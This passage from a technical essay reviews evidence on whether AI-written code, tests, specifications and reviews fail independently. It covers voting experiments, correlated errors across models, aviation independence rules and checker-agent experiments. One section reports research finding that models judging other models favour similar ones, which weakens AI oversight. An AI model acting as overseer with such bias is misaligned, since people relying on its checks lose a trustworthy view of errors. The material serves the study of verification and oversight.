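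The circle fault looks like a shared reasoning mistake, because the specification describes points fitting inside a circle and does not mention the circle through them. As with the students' straight-line fault, a formal specification could avoid the calculation, here by requiring that some point (a, b) lie within distance r of each of the three points. The proof might be difficult, but a program with the circle fault could not satisfy this condition.

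In their summary, Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification, but their list of faults gives only one clear case of ambiguity. Two conditions depend on the angle formed by three points, which a programmer can measure on either side. As with the students' cosine shortcut, rounding to six digits can make the two methods differ in borderline cases. Some Gemini 3.1 Pro programs measured the angle on the opposite side from the reference program. If these are the two programs that shared ten failures, as seems likely, ambiguity explains ten of the 429 coincident inputs.

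*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on using AI to write, defend and test software, argues that humans should keep authority over the specification. It cites as support the finding that failures concentrate at hard or ambiguous clauses. Ghanem may be right, but the circle fault is weak evidence for this, because asking the owner of the requirement would have changed nothing.

### What the vote removed

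Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote within each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average group failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for the average program. Sixty-eight per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs.

That is exactly the number of inputs the circle fault affects. If one program fails alone, the other two outvote it, so the worst program's 10,050 other failures don't affect the result of any group. If two of the three programs have the circle fault, they outvote the correct one on all 419 inputs. The table breaks down the average number of failures per million inputs by cause, using the pattern described above.

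| Cause of failures | One program | Vote among three |
|---|---|---|
| Circle fault, in 18 programs | 157 | 131 |
| Ten inputs on which two programs failed | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Faults that affected one program only | 230 | 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed every failure unique to one program, but only a sixth of those caused by the circle fault. This fault is in 37.5 per cent of the programs. At least two programs in a group of three have it 31 per cent of the time, and at least three in a group of five have it 27 per cent of the time. A much larger group would eventually outvote the fault, because fewer than half of the programs have it.

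If a developer uses a second program only to check the first, and the first has the circle fault, the chance that a randomly chosen second program also has it is 17 in 47, or 36 per cent. In the other 64 per cent of cases, comparing the two programs on enough inputs would expose the fault. This would take many inputs, because a program with this fault passes 200 random tests about 92 per cent of the time.

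Each combination of harness, model and language produced one program, so the experiment cannot show how often a model repeats its own mistake. It also used only one problem, which researchers have written about for forty years, so the models may have seen descriptions of the task and of the students' faults during training.

### Twelve models on contest problems

Ghanem refers to two 2026 studies that replicated the 1986 experiment with coding agents. The other, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), is only a loose replication. The researchers asked the same question about independence, but used 224 programming-contest problems and had the models write programs directly, without a harness.

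The researchers used twelve models, five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three kinds of prompt. One prompt only asked for a solution, another asked the model to reason step by step, and a third asked for something unconventional. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt, making 900 programs per problem. The researchers had left out very short problems and those that nearly all or very few earlier programs solved. They then discarded any program that failed any of three basic tests, which removed about 41 per cent of the programs.

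To measure how far two programs' failures overlap, they counted the tests that both failed. Suppose the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests. If the failures fell on tests at random, the expected number of shared failures would be

E = F₁F₂ / T

The score is the difference between the observed number O and E, measured in standard deviations:

Z = (O − E) / √Var, where Var = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))

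If two programs each fail three of ten tests, E is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7. The score is 3 if they fail the same three tests and −1.3 if they have no failures in common. Because the formula uses each program's own number of failures, two programs do not get a high score just for failing often.

On ordinary tests the average score was 2.04, compared with zero for independent programs. In a typical problem, 65.9 per cent of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. The score treats all tests as equally hard, so a test that most programs fail raises it even if their faults have nothing in common, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. A high score could therefore reflect either similar reasoning or differences in test difficulty.

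For edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs rose to 71.8 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that difficult inputs make failures more alike. However, part of the increase comes from the formula, which gives a higher score for the same degree of overlap when there are more tests. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases. Two programs with identical failures score √(T − 1) on T tests, which is 3 for the ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the edge cases.

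### A second model against a second attempt

The experiment also compared voting among programs from one model with voting among programs from different models. Nogueira and colleagues measured how much more often a group solved a problem than its average member did, then divided this by the gain expected if failures were independent. They call this ratio *redundancy effectiveness*. A value of 1 means voting achieved the whole expected gain, and 0 means it achieved none.

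For groups of five programs, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44. If the programs had failed independently, voting would therefore have raised average reliability to roughly 0.95. The next table shows how effectiveness changed when every program in a group shared a model, language or prompt.

| What the programs shared | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
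|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. All twelve models did better in groups of three with other models than in groups made up only of their own programs. Changing the prompt, for example to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference to which inputs the programs failed on.

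The absolute reliability figures are somewhat doubtful. Of the programs that passed the basic tests, 68 per cent passed all the other tests, which is hard to reconcile with an average reliability of 0.88. The comparisons between groups are probably more dependable.

Pairs of models also varied greatly in how similar their failures were. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, with a score of 0.80 and an effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 were among the most similar, with a score of 2.40. No combination beat the best single model. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS together reached a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

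These results understate how useful a second model can be as a check. A weak model can make a vote return the wrong answer, but a check only has to expose a disagreement that a person can then investigate. A weaker model that fails on different inputs can do that, though it will also raise some false alarms.

### Programs that fail for the same reason

Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. One problem required a program to work out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 programs they examined for it failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. Comparing the programs by which tests they failed would make them look more diverse than they are. Eleven of the 34 came from a single model, Qwen2.5-Coder (7B).

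In another problem, many programs timed out on large inputs because they repeated a step K times instead of using a formula. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that timed out, and the strongest models wrote none. This kind of fault raises the overlap score, but a specification would not normally share it, because a postcondition usually sets no time limit.

### Do better models make the same mistakes?

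Two 2025 studies of question answering suggest that different models make the same mistakes more often as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. The baseline is how often they would agree if they guessed at random among the wrong options.

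| Source of the answers | Models | Agreement when both wrong | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Two models agreed on their errors more often if they shared a developer or an architecture, and also if they were more accurate. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 5 percentage points more often than two average models on the Hugging Face data, and 13.5 points more often on HELM. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade another's. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grading model accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. A test that repeats the program's error accepts wrong output in the same way.

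In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models with CAPA, a metric that corrects for the agreement two accurate models would show by chance. They found that models judging other models' answers favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for capability, and that models' errors become more correlated as capability rises. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens this trend.

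Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. Failures by stronger models resembled other models' failures less than those by weaker models did, although each stronger model's own attempts still failed alike. The findings are easier to reconcile because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers were the same, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests and did not compare the wrong outputs.

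The remaining mistakes also differ between the two kinds of test. In the programming study, weak models shared simple faults, such as slow loops, that strong models avoided. On multiple-choice questions, accurate models may err mostly where one wrong answer is very tempting or the official answer is mistaken, which would make them appear to err together.

When checking a specification against code, it matters more whether the wrong answers agree, because different wrong answers still expose a problem. The figures of 42 and 60 per cent show that models often choose the same wrong answer, though a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers and a program can go wrong in many more ways.

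Asking one model repeatedly is not a reliable substitute for asking different models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate course, with 50 attempts at each question. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate. In an exploratory comparison, GPT models shared wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than chance predicts. The comparison did not establish this for the more capable Claude Opus 4.7.

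### Choosing models that fail differently

A developer who wants to choose a second model by testing many pairs needs a large set of problems with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failure from ordinary text instead. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how differently the models wrote.

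Their measure relies on file compression. A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with the same patterns compress better together than two with different ones. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of x followed by y, the distance is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately. The distance between them is 0.75 if they compress to 1,900 bytes together, and 0.21 if they compress to 1,250. Tieman and Markou also measured the distances after shuffling the bytes of each text. Shuffling destroys the order but keeps the character frequencies, so they could subtract the part of the distance that came from those frequencies alone.

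They then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks, after correcting for chance. This excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the pairs whose texts were most alike to 0.086 among those whose texts differed most. It barely changed with differences in the meaning of the responses, from 0.141 at one end to 0.139 at the other.

The method takes little compute and needs no access to a model's internals, but the relationship is weak. With capability and meaning held constant, the rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks, though clearly different from zero on only four. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test the method on code, and they leave open whether choosing such pairs makes a system of several models more reliable.

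### Precise problems and loose requirements

Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems because these have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, so most of the overlap they found comes from shared reasoning mistakes and similar inefficiencies. A developer who asks a second model to specify the refund rule worries instead that both models will misread it in the same way.

The researchers argue that their problems are a best case for independence, so if failures are not independent there, they are unlikely to be in commercial software, where requirements are ambiguous and change. That is plausible, but readers can also interpret an ambiguous sentence in different ways, as they did with most of the loose passages in the PODS specification. Failures could therefore overlap more or less on loose requirements than on precise ones.

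*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) addresses code generation from ambiguous requirements. It notes that common benchmarks such as HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench use well-defined requirements, so good results on them do not show how a model handles a sentence with several plausible meanings. To find out whether a second model is a useful check, researchers would also have to record which meaning each model chose and compare the choices within and between models.

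The chance that a specification repeats a misreading already in the code depends on more than the overall rate of misreading. Suppose ten models misread the refund rule 60 per cent of the time overall. This could happen in two different ways, and the table shows the chance of a repeated misreading for each.

| How the models misread the rule | Same model writes the specification | Different model writes it |
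|---|---|---|
| Every model misreads it in 60% of attempts | 60% | 60% |
| Six models always misread it and four never do | 100% | 56% |

In the first case, using a second model is no better than asking the first model again. In the second case, it is a real improvement, though the second model still repeats the misreading more than half the time. The consistent wrong answers Ding reports, and the fact that voting among one model's answers helps little, suggest that models often repeat their own mistakes, as in the second case. But in CodeT's experiments, one Codex model wrote both correct programs and misreadings for the sorting problem, which is closer to the first case.

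Ghanem proposes a ratio to measure the benefit of a particular checker when one model writes programs and another looks for flaws in them. The ratio divides the checker's miss rate on the first model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. If the checker misses half of the first model's flaws but only a fifth of the others, the ratio is 2.5. A value of 1 would indicate independence. The two sets of flaws would have to be equally hard to find, because the ratio could also exceed 1 if the first model's flaws were subtler.

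In an experiment on misreadings, the flawed programs would follow a plausible but unintended meaning of a sentence in the requirements, and the checker would write its specification from the same sentence. Someone would have to decide in advance which meaning was intended and not reveal it to either model.

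## Separating the checker from the author: from aviation rules to coding agents

### What the standards require

Aviation has long required someone other than the author to check critical software. Makers of aircraft software followed the guideline DO-178B from 1992 until DO-178C replaced it in 2012. DO-178B sorts software into levels by the worst effect of a failure and sets objectives for each level, some of them "with independence". For those, the person who verifies an item, such as a requirement or a piece of source code, must not be its author, and the project must document the separation. This applies to 25 of the 66 objectives at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 14 of 65 at level B, and 2 of 57 at level C. A qualified tool can sometimes replace the second person. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes these guidelines jointly with its American counterpart, applies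 the same rule to the two most demanding classes of tool, whose developers should not write the verification cases.

IEEE standard 1012 covers *independent verification and validation* (IV&V) and calls for three kinds of independence. *Why IV&V Matters*, a Georgia state document, defines them. Technical independence means none of the checkers worked on the development. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation and can report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget.

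These rules stop a tired or hurried author from approving their own work and a manager with a deadline from suppressing a bad report, but they protect less against a misreading. An outside firm that meets all three conditions would still start from the booking owner's sentence about refunds, and its testers could misread it as the developer did. A report for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reconstructs the safety argument implicit in DO-178C and describes it as placing "foundational reliance" on the system requirements.

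### A stand-in for a statistical property

Ghanem argues that the three kinds of independence were only ever stand-ins for a statistical property, and that they stop working when both parties use the same language model. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake on task x, and t(x) the chance that the checker then misses it. If the two work separately,

Pr(mistake escapes) = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

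This is Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programs, with a checker in place of the second program. Multiplying the two error rates together assumes that the covariance is zero, which is too optimistic if the builder and the checker find the same tasks hard.

Two companies with separate staff, managers and budgets satisfy IEEE 1012 even if both license the same model, and they then share whatever that model tends to get wrong. Ghanem lists six things that two parties can have in common:

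- training data
- the model's ancestry, such as a common base model
- the training procedure and vendor
- the tools and prompts around the model
- the method of checking
- the source of the expected answer

Switching to another vendor changes the third and part of the second. Using a proof checker or another conventional tool changes the fifth. None of these changes the sixth, so no check that assumes the specification is correct will catch a mistake in it.

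Ghanem's claim that builder, defender and tester fail together when they share a model is still a hypothesis, as he acknowledges, because nobody has measured it for all three roles. Organisational separation never guaranteed statistical independence between people either, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. A shared model probably makes the dependence stronger, and it also makes the dependence harder to notice because the organisation chart looks the same as before.

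### A fresh conversation and another vendor's model

Sion and April translate the IEEE's conditions into rules for coding agents. The checker must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The program that runs the builder must not start, configure or stop the checker. Financial independence becomes a rule that nobody may reward the checker for the builder's success. The checker reports a failing input to the builder but does not share its tests or a repair, so the builder cannot tune the code to the tests.

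The researchers tested the arrangement on three small web-style services, for documents and payments, room booking, and equipment loans. Each service had a specification of ten requirements. The researchers wrote the documents service themselves, and two language models that played no other part in the experiment wrote the other two. Each service had a correct program and a set of variants, each with one small fault that the visible tests did not catch, for 46 faults in all. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote its own tests. Checkers then wrote separate tests, and the researchers counted how many faulty variants each set of tests would have caught over five runs.

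The last column of the results table covers the documents service, whose specification deliberately left five points open. One was whether a payment request may have an empty *idempotency key*, the label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught, as first scored | Faults caught, rescored (of 230) | Runs that queried the empty key (of 5) |
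|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 196 | 0 |
| Same model, new conversation, specification only | 90.6% | 216 | 3 |
| Same model, new conversation, specification and code | 93.7% | 219 | 0 |
| Same model, new conversation, specification first, then code | 95.4% | 221 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 85.1% | 200 | 0 |

Sion and April had to rescore the tests because their test-running software called every test without arguments, which made some valid tests fail on every program. They had discarded 323 tests as invalid, 282 of them because of this error. Originally, the two-stage checker did better on 11 of the 46 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the rest. Rescoring slightly strengthened the main result, with the checker still ahead on 11 faults and the builder on none.

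The builder's final program passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, so none of this was a shared misreading. The problem was that the builder's own tests were incomplete. In the documents service, for instance, it correctly tied idempotency keys to the user but never tested this, so a variant that tied them to the login session instead passed all the builder's tests. A new conversation helped by supplying tests that the builder had not thought of, but this doesn't show what happens when the builder has misunderstood the requirement.

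The last column is more relevant to that question. Only checkers that had worked from the specification before seeing any code asked about the empty key. The checker that received the code and the specification together never asked, perhaps because the code already settled what an empty key should do. Seeing code also lowered fault detection from 25 to 14 per cent when models wrote tests after reading a faulty program. But the pattern in the last column comes from five runs of one service, and GPT-5.5 never asked even though it also began with the specification alone. No checker asked whether an administrator may read everybody's documents, the open question that Sion and April use to illustrate their method.

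GPT-5.5, the other vendor's model, caught fewer faults than the same-model checker, which did better on thirteen faults (ten after rescoring) and worse on none. This is compatible with the voting experiments on contest problems, where mixing models did help. The faults here were edits to a correct program, so they did not reflect the tendencies of the builder's model, and a checker with different tendencies had no advantage in finding them. The test also compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this task.

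The separate checkers used between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per service, in addition to those the builder used. Between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent of their tests were truly wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a release. Even after the software correction, the two-stage checker would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open, so a person had to decide whether the program or the test was at fault.

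### Two calculations and one definition

A new conversation at least gives the checker a chance to read the requirement afresh. Many projects instead calculate the same figure twice and compare the results. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes how such a comparison failed in a study of two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak and the General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects (GCAT).

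The study counted seven kinds of defect, including objects that one catalogue lists as gone and the other as still in orbit. A Python program computed each count from the source files, and a set of queries computed it again from a graph database built from the same files. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three of the counts were wrong. The largest error was in the number of objects whose fate the catalogues disagree on. Both methods gave 932, and the figure was later corrected to 220.

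Both calculations imported the same list of GCAT status codes meaning "gone" and treated every other code as "in orbit". But a GCAT code records the event that ended one phase of an object's history. GCAT's record for the spacecraft Gemini 8 ends when it docked with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. These are two events in one mission, yet both calculations reported a contradiction. They used different languages and data structures, which can expose programming mistakes, but neither could detect an error in the list they shared.

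Rovai then tested whether a language model would do better if asked for an independent check. Each prompt contained the faulty Python code and asked for a second way to compute the count. Some prompts asked for an "independent" path, some forbade sharing code with the first path, and some added GCAT's own definitions of the codes. Three Claude models each made five attempts at each version of the prompt, with no access to tools or files. The table gives the number of attempts that returned the wrong figure of 932.

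| Request | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a second path | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Independent" path | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sharing code forbidden | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Independent", with GCAT's definitions | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sharing code forbidden, with GCAT's definitions | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All requests | 23 of 25 (92%) | 24 of 25 (96%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

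The error appeared in 72 of the 75 attempts. One of the other three could not read the input file and returned zero, and another stopped at codes with undocumented suffixes. Only the third would have exposed the mistake. It was an Opus program that included its own check for unclassified codes and stopped to list them.

With GCAT's definitions in the prompt, 29 of 30 attempts still returned 932. One Opus program described the explosion and collision codes correctly in its comments, noting that an exploded object continues as debris, but then grouped them exactly as the faulty code it had been shown did. Because the program had new names, a new structure and comments citing the documentation, a reviewer might reasonably think it was written independently.

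The experiment covers one task and one family of models. Every prompt included the faulty code, so the experiment measures copying from context, not how often a model would make the same mistake from the definitions alone. But for a developer in the same position, asking for independence or forbidding shared code changes how the second program looks and has little effect on what it computes.

Going back to the source did not fully solve the problem for the human author either, because documentation can also be misread. Rovai first corrected the count by reading GCAT's documentation and arrived at 261. That was wrong too, because it treated every explosion as the end of an object, and all but two of the collisions in the 261 were mistakes of the same kind. For example, the satellites Cosmos 2251 and Iridium 33, which collided in 2009, have later entries in a GCAT file that the study had not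 used. Rovai found that file by reading the definitions line by line, and using it removed 42 objects from the count and added one.

### A list of rules for the tester

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) changed what the tester knows. They wrote short Python tasks in which a one-line request, the *ticket*, leaves out some of the intended behaviour. One task asks for a function that forces a number to lie between a lower and an upper limit. The ticket does not cover what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one. A separate list of four or five rules requires the function to report an error in that case.

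Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs for the eight main tasks from the tickets alone, and 30 of the 48 programs were faulty. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests for every arm without seeing the code. Each arm had the same number of tests, except one with twice as many, and only the information in the prompt varied. The researchers used their own hidden set of tests to determine which programs were faulty.

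| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket | 0 |
| Ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| Ticket and rules, written as one paragraph | 27 |
| Ticket and rules, written as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

The tester caught three more faults when the rules were written as a list instead of a paragraph, but having the rules at all made the larger difference. The rules also kept faulty code from misleading the tester. When the researchers showed the testers 24 faulty programs, the one with rules still caught all 24, while the one told to try edge cases fell from seven to none.

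Haeri and Ghelichi consider the objection that the rules leak the answers because they restate what the hidden tests check. They reply that the comparison group also knew to try invalid inputs, and that the hidden tests are broader than the rules. On four further tasks, the tester with rules caught only 9 of 12 faulty programs, which could not have happened if the rules and hidden tests were the same. They add that they were measuring how much a specification helps, since nobody doubted that it would.

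The reply shows that the two are not identical, but it does not remove the leak. The comparison group knew to try odd inputs but had to guess what should happen. The rule about the reversed limits gives the exact case that the hidden tests check. The leak is interesting for the question of shared misreadings, though, because someone who knew the intended behaviour wrote it down, and the tester could not have learned it from the ticket.

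The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. In a later run through a different service, the same tester caught all 30 of the same faulty programs without the rules when it was told to try edge cases. With other models as testers, the rules raised detection by 7 to 50 percentage points. On 24 problems from HumanEval, where the descriptions are already precise, the rules made almost no difference. Testers caught 13 of 22 faulty programs with the rules and 14 without them.

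To test whether a model could write the rules itself, Haeri and Ghelichi gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the ticket and the function's signature and asked for as many rules as the human list contained. Tests based on the model's rules caught 47 per cent of the faults, while tests based on the human rules caught all of them. The model's rules restated what the ticket covered and left out what it omitted. For the range function, they included the harmless case of two equal limits but not reversed limits. When the prompt asked specifically for errors and boundary cases, detection rose to 100 per cent, but the model also invented requirements. One of its rules required a function for reading Roman numerals to reject lower-case letters, which the researchers had meant it to accept, and the tests wrongly failed a third of the correct programs.

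The researchers also deliberately added a rule that endorsed the fault. Detection stayed at 30 of 30, but only because the correct rule was still in the list and its test still failed. When the misreading is shared, the list has no correct rule. If the developer of the booking service writes the list, it will start with a rule granting refunds in the last 24 hours before the event, and the tester will enforce that rule.

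### Making developers write more down

A fuller specification may still help the developer notice a choice. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, gave each of 72 people with training in requirements engineering one of two loosely worded tasks, such as suggesting meeting times that "respect typical working hours". All used ChatGPT-4o to write the code. One group of 24 started right away. Another first filled in a template covering goals, inputs, outputs, constraints and examples of correct behaviour. The last group's template also asked for *invariants* (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

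| Group | Failed tests, of 33 | Fully correct programs, of 24 | Programmers' estimate of their own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written specification | 21.54 | 0 | 23 points too high |
| Short template | 19.67 | 0 | 6 points too high |
| Full template | 11.38 | 1 | 22 points too low |

The full template nearly halved the failures, while the short one had little effect. The difference among the three groups is highly significant in a simple comparison. In a model that adjusts for the task, the full template still halves the expected number of failures, but the result is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The full template plausibly reduces failures, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

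Onagh and Nayebi also report that specifications with acceptance criteria, which are concrete examples of correct behaviour, were associated with lower test results. But in the templates they print, only the short one has a heading for acceptance criteria, so the association may largely reflect the difference between the template groups rather than a weakness in checking requirements by example.

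In the last column, full specifications replaced people's overconfidence in their code with underconfidence of about the same size, which complicates the paper's conclusion that the specifications improved their judgement. Underconfidence may be the better error for a safety check, because a doubtful developer is more likely to ask somebody.

Participants in this experiment had nobody to ask and received no feedback, and the researchers based the hidden tests on the task descriptions and on "plausible domain rules". A participant could explicitly state working hours of eight to six and still be wrong, which may be part of the reason the best group failed a third of the tests. The template's headings make a developer choose, and a developer who sees two options can find out which is right. But the developer of the booking service, asked for edge cases, might well write "cancellation exactly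 24 hours before the event", which is explicit and mistaken.

### A model as reviewer

A second model can read the requirement and the code and judge whether they match, instead of writing tests. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tried this with correct programs from three benchmarks. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model accepted.

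| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |

Asking for an explanation and a repair made the models report faults that did not exist. In the last column, the model summarised the requirement and the code's behaviour separately, then compared them. That helped GPT-4o most.

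All the programs were correct, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100 per cent, and the study cannot show whether the better prompts improved the models' judgement or just made them more lenient. The models are also old, and GPT-5.5 accepted most correct programs and few wrong ones when it reviewed contest programs step by step.

Even a good reviewer of this kind judges the code against the owner's sentence. The refund method fits one reading of that sentence, so the reviewer may approve it, or may object that a refund for the latest cancellations makes little business sense. That objection would be valuable, but the developer will probably ignore it if the reviewer also rejects a large share of correct programs.

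### What each measure separates

The next table groups the measures by how the checker differs from the author. Its last column assumes that the developer has already misread the refund rule, and that anyone who reads the owner's sentence afresh has a 60% chance of misreading it the same way. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Measure | What it separates | What both sides still share | Chance of repeating the misreading |
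|---|---|---|---|
| The developer restates the rule in a formal language or a list | Notation | The developer's reading | 100% |
| A model adds an "independent" calculation with the code in view | Notation | The definition in the code | Close to 100% |
| The developer fills in a fuller template | Notation | The developer's reading, unless a heading prompts a question | Below 100%, by an unknown amount |
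| Another person or firm writes the tests | Author and organisation | The owner's sentence | 60% |
| The same model writes tests in a new conversation, without the code | Context | The sentence and the model | 60%, or more if the model always reads it the same way |
| Another company's model writes the tests or reviews the code | Context and model | The sentence and much of the training data | About 60% |
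| The owner writes the rules or decides a concrete case | Source of meaning | Nothing that depends on the sentence | 0%, if the case distinguishes the readings |

In every row but the last, the checker has to work out the owner's intention from her sentence and general knowledge. The sentence fits both readings, and general knowledge only makes one more likely, since cooling-off periods are common. Suppose seven in ten businesses that write this sentence mean a cooling-off period. A perfect reader who always chose the likelier meaning would still be wrong about the other three. Ten such readers would all agree and make the same mistakes, because they start from the same evidence. The checker can learn what this owner wants only from her or from something she has already decided, such as past refunds or her printed terms.

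The owner doesn't need to read a formula to say what the program should do. The developer can ask her about a customer who books 240 hours before an event and cancels 216 hours later, exactly 24 hours before it starts. The developer's program would refund 100 but the owner would refund nothing, which reveals the misreading.

The case has to be one where the readings differ, and at most hours they agree. Developers cannot look for the difference directly because they do not know which reading they missed, but they can ask about the boundaries in their own programs. The refund program returns nothing at hour 215 and 100 at hour 216. If the owner's rule gives the same answer at both hours, the program must be wrong at one of them. Asking the owner about one case on each side of a boundary is therefore enough to reveal any boundary the owner does not share. The developer's own tests used the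 same two cases, but they passed because the developer supplied the expected answers.

This does not work for a rule the developer has left out. If discounted tickets are never refundable and nobody mentioned it, the program has no boundary there, so no question will cover it. One answer also does not settle the whole rule. A developer who hears that hour 216 earns no refund knows the reading is wrong but still has to learn when refunds do apply. That takes at least one question about hour 3 and probably two more around hour 24.

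The developer should also ask the owner what the customer gets back, rather than whether 100 looks right. In Ghanem's view, exposure to a machine makes a person less independent of it. People who read a program's answer first tend to adopt its assumptions, and he cites research in which people relied on a machine less when they had to commit to a judgement before seeing its answer.

The main demand is on the owner's time. In Haeri and Ghelichi's eight main tasks, the human lists contained 38 rules, and a person had to add or correct five of them in the model's drafts. At the same rates, a system with 200 similar functions would have about 950 rules, of which about 125 would need a person who knows the business. Finding those rules is the larger problem, because missing or mistaken rules don't stand out and someone has to review the whole list. Haeri and Ghelichi note that writing the rules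 is light work and that the hard part is knowing the right behaviour in each edge case.

The owner can also be careless or undecided. Ghanem argues that she should have the last word because she is entitled to decide what the software should do, and he does not claim that she is always right. If she and her accountant disagree about a cancellation at exactly 24 hours, no checker can tell the developer which answer to implement. She and the accountant have to agree on a refund policy first.
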